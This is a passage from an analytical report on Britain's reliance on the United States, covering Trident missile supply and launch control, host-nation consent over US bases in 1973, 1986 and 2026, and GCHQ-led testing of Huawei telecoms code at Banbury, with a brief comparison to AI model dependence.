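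The Polaris Sales Agreement of April 1963 turned these promises into contractual terms for supplying the missiles. Britain paid the American price plus 5% towards development costs. Its first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968. In 1982 the two governments extended the agreement to cover Trident, which entered British service in 1994.

The right Britain gained in the Nassau agreement was narrower than its old veto over American bombs, since it covered only Britain's own weapons. But it was more useful, because British crews had those weapons on board.

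### Who can order a launch?

An order to fire Trident can take a NATO route or a national one, and both require the prime minister's agreement. *The British Bomb and NATO* (Davis, 2015) describes the NATO route that officials worked out in the 1960s. NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, would consult the US president and then send the order to a British naval officer in the alliance's Atlantic command. That officer would consult the prime minister before passing it on. On the national route, the prime minister and a senior deputy send the order through the naval headquarters at Northwood, near London.

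*The Future of the UK's Strategic Nuclear Deterrent* (2006), the UK government's reply to the committee, states that the order to fire is sent using British equipment and codes. It adds that the submarines can operate without the American GPS satellites, and that the missile does not use GPS because it carries its own guidance system. No public evidence suggests that the United States has an electronic lock on the missiles.

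Britain plans to join a second nuclear mission on very different terms. In June 2025 it announced that it would buy at least 12 F-35A jets able to carry American nuclear bombs. British pilots would fly the jets, but the United States would keep control of the bombs, according to the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026).

It is harder to say whether a prime minister would ever fire Trident against American wishes. Davis considers it inconceivable, yet Britain's main argument for the value of its force to NATO depends on the possibility. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, made that argument to the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's inquiry, *The UK's future relationship with the US* (2025). He said a Russian leader might gamble that one of Washington and London would not respond to an attack, but could never believe that neither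 would.

Invented numbers show what this argument assumes. Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States would not respond and a 50% chance that Britain, deciding alone, would not. The chance that neither responds is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. But if Moscow thinks Britain would fire only with American approval, the chance stays at 20% and the British force adds no deterrence. The argument is awkward for Britain because it implies that the American promise to defend Europe might fail. Defense One's *Don't abandon the US-UK nuclear relationship* (2026), by Jamie Kwong of the Carnegie Endowment, acknowledges doubts about whether Moscow expects Britain ever to act alone, but reports that Russia seems to regard the British force as credible.

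### Trident piece by piece

The table lists the system's main parts. The last column is a rough inference, because Britain keeps its stocks of missiles and spare parts secret.

| Part | Who controls it | If American help stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Order to fire | Britain | No time limit |
| Targeting | Britain for its own plans; Britain and its allies for NATO's | Existing plans would still work, but updates would become harder within a few years |
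| Submarines | Britain builds and crews them, with some American equipment | Several years, depending on spares |
| Warheads | Britain builds and maintains them, with some American components | Several years, depending on spares |
| Aeroshells (the cones that protect warheads on re-entry) | The United States makes them | Existing ones would last for years, but Britain could not buy more |
| Missiles | The United States makes them; Britain has bought a share of a common pool | Only the missiles already in British hands |
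| Missile overhaul | The United States, at Kings Bay, Georgia | A few years, until overhauls fall due |

Britain paid for a share of a pool of missiles that it holds in common with the US Navy, but no particular missile is permanently British. Critics often say that Britain leases its missiles, while Chatham House's *The UK's nuclear deterrent relies on US support* (2025) says that Britain purchased them. Both descriptions are partly right. A submarine collects missiles at Kings Bay and returns them there for overhaul every few years. In 2010 the government said that each submarine would carry no more than eight working missiles. It no longer confirms that limit, but if the limit still holds and three of the four submarines are armed, Britain has about 24 missiles at any time.

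The warheads are more British than the missiles, but less so than ministers suggest by calling them "sovereign". Scientists at Aldermaston in Berkshire design and build them, but the current warhead closely follows the American W76. *We need an independent defence policy* (2026), by the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), says the American parts include the aeroshell, the arming and firing system, the neutron initiators that help start the chain reaction, and the gas transfer system. The gas includes tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by about 5.5% a year, so technicians have to replenish it regularly. CND wants Britain to give up nuclear weapons, but it attributes the list to the government.

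BAE Systems builds the submarines at Barrow-in-Furness, and Rolls-Royce develops their reactors in Derby. The next class, Dreadnought, will use a missile compartment that the British and American navies designed together, a navigation subsystem from Lockheed Martin and fire controls from General Dynamics. For now, the submarines' age is a more pressing problem than their American parts. The present four entered service between 1994 and 2001 with a design life of 25 years, which all of them have now reached or passed. In 2006 the government thought they might last until the mid-2020s, but their replacements will not arrive until the early 2030s.

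### Months or a decade?

The best-known estimate of how long the British force would survive alone comes from the Trident Commission, which the think tank BASIC ran from 2011 to 2014. Its chairmen were a former Labour defence secretary, a former Conservative defence and foreign secretary, and a former leader of the Liberal Democrats. Its members included a former head of the armed forces, according to BASIC's *The Trident Commission*. The commission concluded that if the United States withdrew its cooperation completely, the force would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years", according to a press report preserved by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to news articles. It still advised Britain to keep Trident, as reported by Grossman (2014) in *The U.K. Is Fine With Its Fleet of Nuclear Subs*.

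The UK Defence Journal's *What is Operational Independence, and Why is Trident Considered Operationally Independent* gives a much longer estimate of several years, "perhaps a decade or more", for the system to degrade seriously. It gives no source for the figure but supports it by citing Britain's stockpiles, spare components, trained staff and maintenance facilities.

Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which American support would end. The commission considered a complete withdrawal, which would presumably end software support, technical advice and spares as well as missile overhauls. The longer estimate assumes that Britain could rely on its existing stocks. The two estimates may also use different definitions of failure. Keeping one submarine at sea at all times takes a steady flow of parts and serviced missiles, so a break in supply could end those patrols fairly soon.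 A single submarine with working missiles might remain dangerous for years afterwards, although nobody could be sure how many would still fly. Britain tests its missiles off Florida under American supervision, and its tests in 2016 and 2024 both failed.

Even on the longer estimate, Britain would not be independent in procurement. Suppose American help ended and Britain took 15 years to develop its own missile. It would have no reliable deterrent for about five years if Trident lasted a decade without help, and for more than 14 years if Trident lasted six months. Chatham House suggests that buying French missiles might be quicker, if they could be made to work in British submarines. Britain would probably need new launch tubes, because the French M51 is about 2.3 metres wide and Trident about 2.1.

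### The 2024 extension and the next warhead

The part of the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement that covers trade in nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons used to expire unless Britain and the United States renewed it, which they usually did every ten years. In 2024 they made it indefinite. They also widened cooperation on submarine reactors, so that technology and enriched uranium can now move in both directions.

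Making the agreement indefinite protects Britain from a future Congress or president who might let it lapse. CND objects that the change also ended a regular chance for Parliament to review the agreement. Chatham House notes that the agreement is hard to terminate but warns that Washington could ignore it, or threaten to, as leverage. Each government still judges for itself which acts of cooperation serve its security, so the help the agreement permits can slow down or stop while the agreement remains in force.

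Britain will need American help for its next warhead, Astraea. The government is spending £15 billion on its warhead programme during the current Parliament. Aldermaston is designing Astraea alongside the American W93, and both will use a new American aeroshell, the Mk7. In *Britain's Nuclear Subservience*, the physicist Norman Dombey argues that Britain does not need a new warhead and is following a timetable set by the US Navy, which wants the W93 in the mid-2030s. The 1958 agreement does not let either country transfer finished weapons, so Dombey overstates the case when he describes Britain as buying the W93. But he has a point about the timetable, because if the Americans stop making parts for the older design, Britain will have to pay for its own production or replace its warhead when they do.

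Ministers have acted as though the British programme depends on the American one. Although the government called Britain's replacement warhead sovereign, Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, wrote to members of Congress in 2020 urging them to fund the American W93 warhead and telling them that their support was critical to the British one. Some House Democrats tried to withhold the money that summer, but Congress eventually approved it.

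### Can Britain still rely on Washington?

President Trump's return to office in 2025 made these old dependencies a current political issue. In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy urged Britain to prepare for a crisis in which Europe could no longer rely on American support, and to extend its nuclear cooperation with France. JOE's *UK and NATO need to prepare to defend Europe without help* reports that the committee listed the maintenance of Trident missiles among the arrangements that tension with Washington might endanger. A month later, the Lords committee that had heard from Miller blamed the relationship with the United States for "a dependency culture" that had weakened Britain's own capabilities, according to Stars and Stripes' *UK lawmakers' report urges reset of US ties* (2026).

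Ministers usually answer such concerns by talking about who can fire the weapon. In February 2026 an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure the deterrent's autonomy, and the defence minister Luke Pollard replied that it was "completely operationally independent" (Hansard, *Nuclear Deterrent*, 2026). He also mentioned spending on warheads, but the missiles are the harder problem. In March Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, told Keir Starmer, then prime minister, that Britain had to choose between leasing new missiles on the US president's terms and building its own. Starmer answered that Davey did not know what his plan would cost or how it would work.

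Miller was much less worried. He told the Lords committee that allies had doubted American commitment before, including in 1973, and that common interests had always prevailed. But in 1973, according to the historians R. Gerald Hughes and Thomas Robb, Henry Kissinger held up intelligence and nuclear cooperation to put pressure on Edward Heath's government over its European policy. The episode shows that Washington was willing to use Britain's dependence as leverage, but not that it would let the British force fail, since cooperation soon resumed and the Polaris patrols never stopped.

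Washington would also lose something from a break. Kwong notes that British scientists check the work of American weapons laboratories for flaws, and that Britain helps pay to maintain Trident and extend its life. She also expects Britain to limit or end American access to bases such as Fairford in Gloucestershire and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean after a rupture. These losses make a sudden cut-off unlikely, but they would be less effective at preventing delays or higher prices, which would do Washington little harm and be harder for Britain to answer.

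### What France paid for its independence

Kennedy offered France Polaris on terms similar to Britain's, and President de Gaulle refused in January 1963. He wanted France to make its own nuclear decisions, and pointed out that France did not yet have the submarines or warheads for the missiles. The offer was worth far less to France than to Britain, which could already make a hydrogen bomb.

The United States then tried to slow the French programme. In April 1964, in National Security Action Memorandum 294, President Johnson's administration ordered officials to withhold any help that would significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of French nuclear weapons. The order covered private sales as well as exchanges between governments. In the mid-1960s Washington refused licences to export large IBM and Control Data computers to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted them for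 work on a hydrogen bomb. They included the Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. The refusals are a close precedent for today's controls on AI chips.

France took eight and a half years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, while Britain took five. The computer embargo probably accounts for only part of the difference, since China could not buy American computers at all and made the same step in under three years. Pierre Billaud, a physicist on the French project, later blamed poor organisation and not knowing how to use a fission explosion to compress the fusion fuel. By his account, a French scientist thought of the method in 1967, and a hint from William Cook, a British weapons expert, confirmed it.

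The embargo had a larger effect on French industrial policy. De Gaulle launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, in 1966 in response to the embargo and to General Electric's purchase of a controlling stake in Bull, the leading French computer maker. The state backed a new company, CII, whose first large machine was an American design made under licence. CII never became a serious rival to IBM, and in 1976 it merged with a company partly owned by Honeywell, another American firm. The plan's research institute still exists and is now called Inria.

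France's weapons programme succeeded, but in the late 1960s it took roughly half of all French spending on military equipment. The first French missile submarine went on patrol in January 1972, three and a half years after Britain's, and carried a less advanced warhead. France still spends about 13% of its defence budget on nuclear weapons. Chatham House estimates that Trident took about 6% of Britain's defence budget in 2023, but that figure leaves out much of the cost of replacing the system, so the true difference is smaller.

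For this money, France builds its own submarines, missiles and warheads, and no foreign government can halt their maintenance. It also stays out of NATO's nuclear planning, a policy Miller spent more than 15 years trying to change. But the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed in 1989 that American officials had been secretly helping the French since the early 1970s. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them if they were on the wrong track. France already had a working force when this help began, so it could use American advice without depending on it.

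### Holding a weapon and renting a service

Britain's position on AI is weaker than its position on Trident. A Trident submarine at sea carries its missiles and warheads on board, and Washington has no known way to disable them. But when a British official uses an American AI model over the internet, the model stays on the supplier's computers. The supplier can close the account within hours, by its own choice or on the US government's orders. Britain would have no stock to draw on while it looked for a replacement, so *T* is close to zero. The supplier can also restrict one customer or one use without affecting others, which makes a cut-off easier to impose and the threat of one more credible.

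Britain could go on using the missiles already in its submarines after a quarrel with the United States. It could do the same with an AI model only if it had a copy of the weights on computers it ran itself. Hosting the model in a British data centre would not be enough if the supplier still operated the machines.

But an AI model goes out of date much faster than a nuclear weapon. Britain's warhead dates from 1994 and still deters, because cities are no better protected against it now than they were then. A two-year-old model would be of little use to AISI, which would still need American companies to give it access to each new one.

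## Can a host country refuse the use of bases on its soil?

Britain has a stronger legal claim over American aircraft on its soil than over the missiles it buys from the United States. Britain owns the bases, and the United States pays to run those it occupies, according to the UK Defence Journal's *US pays operational costs at bases owned by UK confirms MoD*. Under a 1951 understanding, the United States also needs British agreement before using them in an emergency. Britain withheld that agreement or attached conditions to it in 1973 and 2026, but both times the United States went ahead from elsewhere.

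### What Truman agreed to

American bombers returned to Britain in 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, for a visit meant to last thirty days. The air minister told Parliament they had come under "informal and longstanding arrangements" for goodwill and training. *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom*, Duke's 1985 Oxford thesis, traces how the visit grew into a permanent force of 30,000 under what Duke calls a "gentleman's agreement".

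The Korean War made the lack of terms alarming, because bombers flying from East Anglia could have drawn a Soviet nuclear attack on Britain. Attlee had failed to get a written promise about the bomb itself, but he did reach an understanding on the use of the bases. A later government dated it to October 1951, his last month in office, according to Hansard. Churchill, who often gets the credit, persuaded Truman to reaffirm it publicly. Their communiqué of 9 January 1952 (Truman Library, 1952) describes emergency use of the bases as "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, based on conditions at the time.

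A joint decision implies that either side can refuse, and officials in Washington seem to have read it that way. *Staff Study Prepared by Representatives of the Special Committee* (1952), a top-secret American paper on how a president should decide to use atomic weapons, quotes the communiqué and then advises consulting other governments, especially those "whose consent is required" before the United States can launch atomic strikes from their bases.

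The promise was still much narrower than the old consent clause because it covered only bases in Britain. Murphy and Dean's joint British-American *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (1958) notes that the United States kept the right to withdraw its aircraft and redeploy them elsewhere.

The communiqué also did not define an emergency or explain how the two governments would reach a decision. Murphy and Dean settled the procedure for nuclear attacks, agreeing that the president and the prime minister would speak personally. In December 1957 an MP asked Harold Macmillan which part of the understanding governed the American bombers then on fifteen-minute alert in Britain. Macmillan replied that none did, because the understanding was "not concerned with the state of readiness" of the forces (Hansard, 1957). It does seem to cover conventional weapons, since ministers cited the same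 sentence from the communiqué when an MP asked about those (Hansard, 1986). Classified agreements may fill some of the remaining gaps. In February 2026 the defence minister Al Carns confirmed that such agreements also apply to American use of the bases "in some areas" (Parallel Parliament, *USA*, 2026).

### Two keys for Thor

From 1959 to 1963 Britain also had a veto that it could enforce physically. The United States supplied it with 60 Thor nuclear missiles, which had a range of up to 2,300 miles. Washington first proposed to staff the sites with Americans. The Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom* explains that the British government objected because of political pressure at home, so the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles. The McMahon Act still required the warheads to stay in American hands.

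A launch therefore needed two officers with two keys. The RAF officer's key started the launch sequence, and the American officer's key armed the warhead. The American detachment at each site kept custody of the warheads and waited for release orders from its own government, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Thor agreement of February 1958 called for a joint decision, so Britain had the same formal right over Thor as over the bombers. In practice its position was very different, because the RAF officer could prevent a Thor launch by withholding the British key.

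| | American bombers at British bases | Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | American | British |
| Custody of the warheads | American | American |
| What prevented an attack without British consent | An American promise | The RAF officer's key |
| What Washington could do if Britain refused | Move the aircraft and attack from another country | Nothing with those missiles, which it could not launch alone or move quickly |

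Holding a key did not give Britain influence over American decisions elsewhere. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Macmillan was inclined to use the Thors to avoid escalation, but Twigg and Scott (2000) find that the missiles played no part in the diplomacy. Britain had no second key for the American cruise missiles that arrived at Greenham Common in 1983. Margaret Thatcher's government would have had to buy the missiles to get one, and it chose to rely on the 1952 wording instead.

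### 1973: spy planes and the airlift to Israel

When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Edward Heath's government stayed neutral and stopped arms sales to both sides. It feared for Britain's oil supplies and wanted to keep its policy in line with that of the European Economic Community, which Britain had joined that January. Mosaic's *Britain's Betrayal of Israel during the Yom Kippur War and Its Consequences* (2020) reports that Heath refused to let the Americans resupply Israel from British bases and restricted flights from Britain by the SR-71 Blackbird, their fastest spy plane.

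Britain may have placed conditions on the Blackbird flights rather than banning them. Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, told the US defence secretary, James Schlesinger, that Britain had approved a flight and the Americans had decided not to make it. Schlesinger replied that Britain had insisted on receiving the results and on withholding them from Israel. According to the American record of their meeting, he accepted the first condition as standard but objected to the second. On Cyprus, British files point to an outright ban on spy flights, according to Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*.

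The Americans flew the Blackbirds from New York State and back without landing. Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) records that the lack of a landing base overseas doubled the refuelling force needed. Censors removed the name of the country concerned, but it was probably Britain, since the Americans had expected to land at Mildenhall in Suffolk. The first flight, on 13 October, lasted more than eleven hours and needed fourteen tanker aircraft. The CIA (1973) judged that the flight had provided extensive coverage of the Middle East, with summary information available about 48 hours later.

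The airlift to Israel also went ahead, through the Portuguese Azores. American transport aircraft delivered 22,000 tons of supplies in 32 days, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation. The British position therefore stopped neither operation, but it made the reconnaissance harder and more expensive and allowed Heath to tell Arab governments that Britain had taken no part.

Heath could not keep the bases entirely out of the crisis. On 25 October the United States put its forces on alert worldwide to deter the Soviet Union from intervening, and ministers told Parliament that the alert included every American operational base in Britain (Hansard, 1973). The White House telephoned Cromer shortly beforehand to tell him, but on Macmillan's reading of the understanding it did not need to ask Britain's permission.

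### 1986: permission to bomb Libya

In April 1986 Libyan agents bombed a West Berlin nightclub, killing two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. President Reagan asked Thatcher to let F-111 bombers stationed in England take part in a reprisal, and she agreed. In a letter published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she limited her consent to acts of self-defence against particular targets demonstrably involved in terrorism. She reserved her position on anything broader, and told Parliament that any second raid from Britain would need a new request.

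Her own officials did not regard this as a joint decision. Hughes, in *The US and Britain's special relationship has not been so special*, describes papers obtained under freedom of information law. In one, dated four days before the raid, a defence official drafted a statement that the prime minister had agreed to the use of the aircraft but that the attack was "a national action by the United States". The official worried that Britain might not want to share responsibility for the raid in public, but also that describing its role as mere permission might weaken its control over the bases in future.

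Hughes's conclusion that there was no consultation over the raid goes too far. The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, told Parliament that he had played a full part in consultations after Reagan's first message, including a visit to London by the American envoy Vernon Walters (Hansard 1986). But Britain was being asked to help with an American plan, and it had only about a week to consider the request.

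France, Spain and Italy refused to let the bombers cross their airspace, according to Middle East Eye's *Declassified papers reveal UK political concerns over US attack on Gaddafi*. The F-111s detoured over the Atlantic, which added more than 2,000 miles to the round trip, and bombed Tripoli on 15 April. Aircraft from American carriers in the Mediterranean hit other targets the same night, so a British refusal would have made the raid smaller but probably not prevented it. Thatcher's conditions may have influenced the choice of targets, although no public evidence shows that the Americans removed a target because of them. Her consent was also unpopular in Britain. The government received about 15,000 letters, and most of the British ones were hostile.

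### 2026: refusal, then limited permission

On 10 February 2026 Carns told an MP that the government considers requests to use the bases case by case and discusses the "nature and purpose" of the activity with the Americans (Parallel Parliament). Within days the government had to apply that policy to a war with Iran. The dates below come from the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* (2026) and Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026). Drone Wars UK is a campaign group that opposes the war.

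| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 February | The Times reports that Britain is blocking the use of its bases, including Fairford and Diego Garcia, for strikes on Iran |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel begin their strikes without British bases, and Iran retaliates across the region |
| 1 March | Keir Starmer allows the Americans to use the bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", the destruction of Iranian missiles at source |
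| 2 March | A drone hits the runway of the British base at Akrotiri, Cyprus |
| 6–13 March | Eighteen American bombers arrive at Fairford, where missions begin on 10 March |
| 20 March | The government extends its permission to strikes on missile sites that Iran is using to attack ships in the Strait of Hormuz |
| 8 April | The two sides begin a conditional ceasefire |

The refusal rested on international law. The United Nations Charter allows a state to use force only if the Security Council authorises it or to defend itself or another state against an armed attack. Iran had not attacked first. British media reported that the attorney general had warned of complicity in an unlawful act. According to Just Security, the UN's definition of aggression also covers a state that lets another use its territory for an act of aggression. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases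 blur the line* (2026) interprets that rule less strictly, but agrees that Britain would have risked sharing legal responsibility. Ministers never said in public that the American strikes were unlawful.

Iran's retaliation gave the government a different legal argument. Iranian missiles and drones hit airports, hotels and ports in Gulf states, and regional allies asked Britain for help. The government argued that it could support the use of force in their collective self-defence and notified the Security Council, according to Parallel Parliament. The published summary of the government's legal position limits the permission to strikes on missile facilities involved in attacks on "countries not previously involved in the conflict".

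Critics doubted that anyone could apply that limit during a war. Chatham House points out that, taken literally, it would let an American pilot from Fairford destroy a launcher threatening a Gulf state but not one threatening American troops or Israel. Just Security considers the basic logic sound, but observes that a storage depot or command post can serve both kinds of attack, and that American forces do not run separate defensive and offensive campaigns. Drone Wars UK argues that the flights from Fairford also freed other bases for the offensive. It adds that the government had published no legal case for the 20 March extension when the group wrote its briefing later that month.

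President Trump said he was "disappointed" by the first refusal and that Starmer had taken "too long" to change course, according to The Irish Times' *Starmer's cautious Iran policy sparks Tory fury and Trump disappointment*. He also said Starmer was "no Winston Churchill". The timing was awkward for Britain, which wanted American support for its plans for the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, as the Institute for Government notes.

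The refusal kept American bombers from flying combat missions out of Fairford for the first ten days of the war, but it did not stop the war or delay its start. It also changed the terms on which the bombers later flew, at least on paper. The permission ruled out, for example, missions from England to kill Iranian leaders. The refusal was less successful at keeping Britain out of the war. British jets were shooting down Iranian drones from the beginning, and Iran said that by opening its bases Britain was "participating in aggression".

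### What gives a host's refusal force?

A refusal hurts the guest country only as much as its next best base is worse than the one it wanted. Tehran is about 2,800 miles from Fairford and roughly 7,000 from the bombers' home bases in the central United States. At 550 miles an hour, the round trip takes about ten hours from Fairford and 25 from the home bases, so each bomber could fly perhaps twice as many missions from England. That matters a great deal in a campaign lasting weeks, but much less in an opening attack that the Americans can prepare in advance with missiles, carriers and bases elsewhere.

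Portugal was in a stronger position in 1973. Commercial airlines had refused to fly weapons into a war zone, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, and most of America's European allies did not want its transports landing on their soil. That left Portugal's Azores as the only good stopping point. Even so, Portugal gave way within days under heavy pressure from President Nixon. Turkey held out in 2003, when its parliament voted not to let about 62,000 American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. The United States lost its planned northern front and invaded from Kuwait.

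A veto is also stronger when the guest needs a new decision for each use. Until 1 March 2026 the Americans could not fly from Fairford unless Starmer said yes, so delay worked in Britain's favour. Once he had approved a whole class of targets, the missions could continue unless Britain stopped them, which would have meant a second public quarrel with Trump during a war. Just Security had warned that Britain might find the door "difficult to close", and less than three weeks later the government widened its approval. Britain did not have this problem with the Thor missiles, because a British officer had to turn a key for each launch.

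Finally, a host needs to see what its guest does at a site, whether that is an airfield or a data centre. Duke writes that the public learned partly by accident how much the United States spied from British bases, when the Soviet Union shot down an RB-47 reconnaissance aircraft in 1960. In 2026 defence ministry sources told The Irish Times that the two countries had a long-standing process for identifying targets when they used each other's airbases. But the ministry would not tell journalists whether it approved the Fairford bombers' targets in advance or checked them afterwards.

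Drone Wars UK thinks Britain relied on American assurances. The bombers took their orders from American operations centres, and during the 2003 invasion of Iraq some aircraft from Fairford received their targets only after takeoff. Coalition officers sometimes hold a "red card" that lets them withdraw their own country's aircraft from a strike, but the group thinks Britain probably did not hold one over American bombers. It infers this from how American forces usually work, and could be wrong if there was a secret arrangement. The *United States Military and Security Operations (Oversight) Bill*, a backbench proposal in the UK Parliament, would have required the government to give Parliament's intelligence committee information about American operations from British bases.

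## How well can a country test technology it does not make?

For ten years Britain could learn far more about Huawei's telecoms equipment than it later could about the American bombers' missions from Fairford. Engineers with British security clearance read the Chinese company's source code in a laboratory at Banbury, Oxfordshire, and found hundreds of faults. The government still let phone companies buy the equipment, and changed its mind only after the United States tightened its export controls in 2020.

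A test is binding if a product must pass it to go on sale or stay in use. It is informative if it only produces evidence, which others may act on or ignore. The Banbury tests were informative until a legal change in 2022 made them binding. Aviation regulators already had binding powers when they grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019. As a customer for the F-35 fighter, Britain could only refuse to buy it.

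### Reading Huawei's code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of its senior managers. The staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same level of clearance as intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, approved the list of products the centre would test.

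In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, so the government created an oversight board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the phone companies. Its terms of reference, printed in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, required it to work by consensus but gave GCHQ the final say. The government also paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence, in which Ernst & Young reported no major concerns.

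The centre had deep access, including to Huawei's source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. A binary is the file of machine instructions that equipment runs, and it is built from source code, which programmers write and people can read. To show that the binaries matched the source code it had been given, the centre's engineers had to build the product themselves and compare the result with Huawei's file. They called this check binary equivalence, and a well-run software company can pass it almost routinely.

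Huawei could not reliably show that British inspectors were reading the code used in its products. Its headquarters at first sent the evaluation centre in Banbury only part of the code, and when it sent everything again in 2017, all the packages were larger. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different output from the same input. After much effort, engineers got one product, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably, but no British operator could use that version in its network. By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The code was also poor, and even a perfect match would have shown only that the inspectors were reading the right code.

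The board's conclusions became more critical in 2018 and then barely changed. That year it said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks from Huawei. In 2019 it found no material progress, and reported that the centre had told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues in a year. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak encryption. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the NCSC saw no detailed plan for the money. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* recorded a significant rise in the number of faults. The NCSC attributed the increase to better testing and some especially badly written components, and did not think Huawei's products were getting worse.

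The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further, saying the board had confirmed that Huawei's equipment contained no "backdoors", or hidden ways in (Huawei, 2019). The board could not have confirmed that, because it did not know whether the code in Banbury matched the code running in most British networks. An attacker could also exploit an honest mistake, so ruling out backdoors would have given only limited reassurance.

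### What the centre could do about a fault

When the engineers found a fault, they normally told the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. Each phone company then decided how to manage the risk. Phone companies could also install products without a satisfactory evaluation. One installed a text-messaging system despite problems with the centre's evaluation of it, expecting to upgrade later to a version that the centre would evaluate. The HCSEC Oversight Board noted in 2018 that the company had still not upgraded.

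The NCSC had more influence in an emergency. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for fixed-line networks, and the British side withheld the full details from Huawei while operators protected themselves. Huawei's first repair introduced another major fault, and the NCSC then required it to rewrite the code. Huawei complied, as it did with many smaller requests. Huawei and the operators also dealt with a very large number of circuit boards running an old operating system. They had updated or replaced 17% of the boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020, while a further 23% had reached the end of their supported life. An informative test can change a supplier's behaviour when the supplier wants to keep its customers.

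Testing left ministers to decide whether Huawei should be in the network at all. In January 2020, with the 2018 and 2019 reports already public, they decided that Huawei could supply up to 35% of the 5G access network, which connects phones to the masts. They excluded it from the core, where an operator manages its whole network and holds its most sensitive data. The NCSC advised that Britain could manage the remaining risk, partly because the testers at Banbury understood the equipment's defects so well.

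### How an American rule reversed the decision

In May 2019 Washington had put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Huawei coped better than many expected, because the rules generally ignored foreign-made products with less than 25% American content, and because it had stockpiled parts and could design many of its own chips.

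On 15 May 2020 the US government closed that route. Its new rule covered Huawei-designed chips made with American tools, regardless of how much American content the chips contained. Almost every advanced chip factory used such tools. That July, the NCSC explained that the rule harmed the British system in two ways.

First, it threatened the testing. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was also on the Entity List, so Huawei could no longer lawfully send the centre some of the equipment and designs it needed. The NCSC concluded that this prevented the centre from operating effectively. The two sides solved the problem on 1 November 2020 by moving the centre into a new company. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* called this the only option for keeping the centre going.

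Second, the rule would change the products. Huawei could redesign its equipment around other companies' standard chips, but the NCSC doubted that it could do this safely, and Washington could easily ban those chips too. Or Huawei could try to recreate the chip industry without American tools, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. Banbury's 40 or so staff would then have had to assess unfamiliar tools as well as the equipment made with them.

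On 14 July 2020 ministers banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G after the end of that year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) presented the decision as a response to the American sanctions. The oversight board, which knew the test results best, had no input into the decision. Johnston (2020), in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*, reported that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years.

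The technical case was sound, but it was also politically convenient. The Trump administration had pressed London for more than a year to exclude Huawei, and in March 2020 a rebellion by Conservative MPs had cut the government's majority to 24 in a vote on the issue. Trump claimed credit for the ban on the day it was announced. The American rule gave ministers a reason to reverse their policy without admitting it had been wrong. It also removed much of their choice, since Britain could not lift the sanctions, and keeping Huawei would have meant relying on equipment its own experts could no longer vouch for.

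The government treated fibre broadband differently. Only Huawei and Nokia supplied fibre equipment in Britain on a large scale, and the NCSC judged that depending on Nokia alone would be riskier than keeping Huawei for a transitional period. The agency wrote that in almost any other circumstance it would have advised against new Huawei equipment in both types of network.

### From advice to law

The government relied mainly on advice to operators until the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 gave ministers a specific power to restrict a named supplier. Companies that disobeyed could be fined up to 10% of turnover. In October 2022 ministers used the power to send legal directions to 35 operators, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022).

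The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* made the Banbury tests binding. From 14 April 2023, an operator could not use any remaining Huawei equipment unless the centre, or a replacement that ministers approved, had first evaluated its security risk. The same rule applied to new software updates, except for emergency repairs. The operator also had to reasonably conclude, in light of the results, that the equipment was at least comparable in quality and security to a competitor's. Under these rules, the company that installed the untested messaging system would have broken the law.

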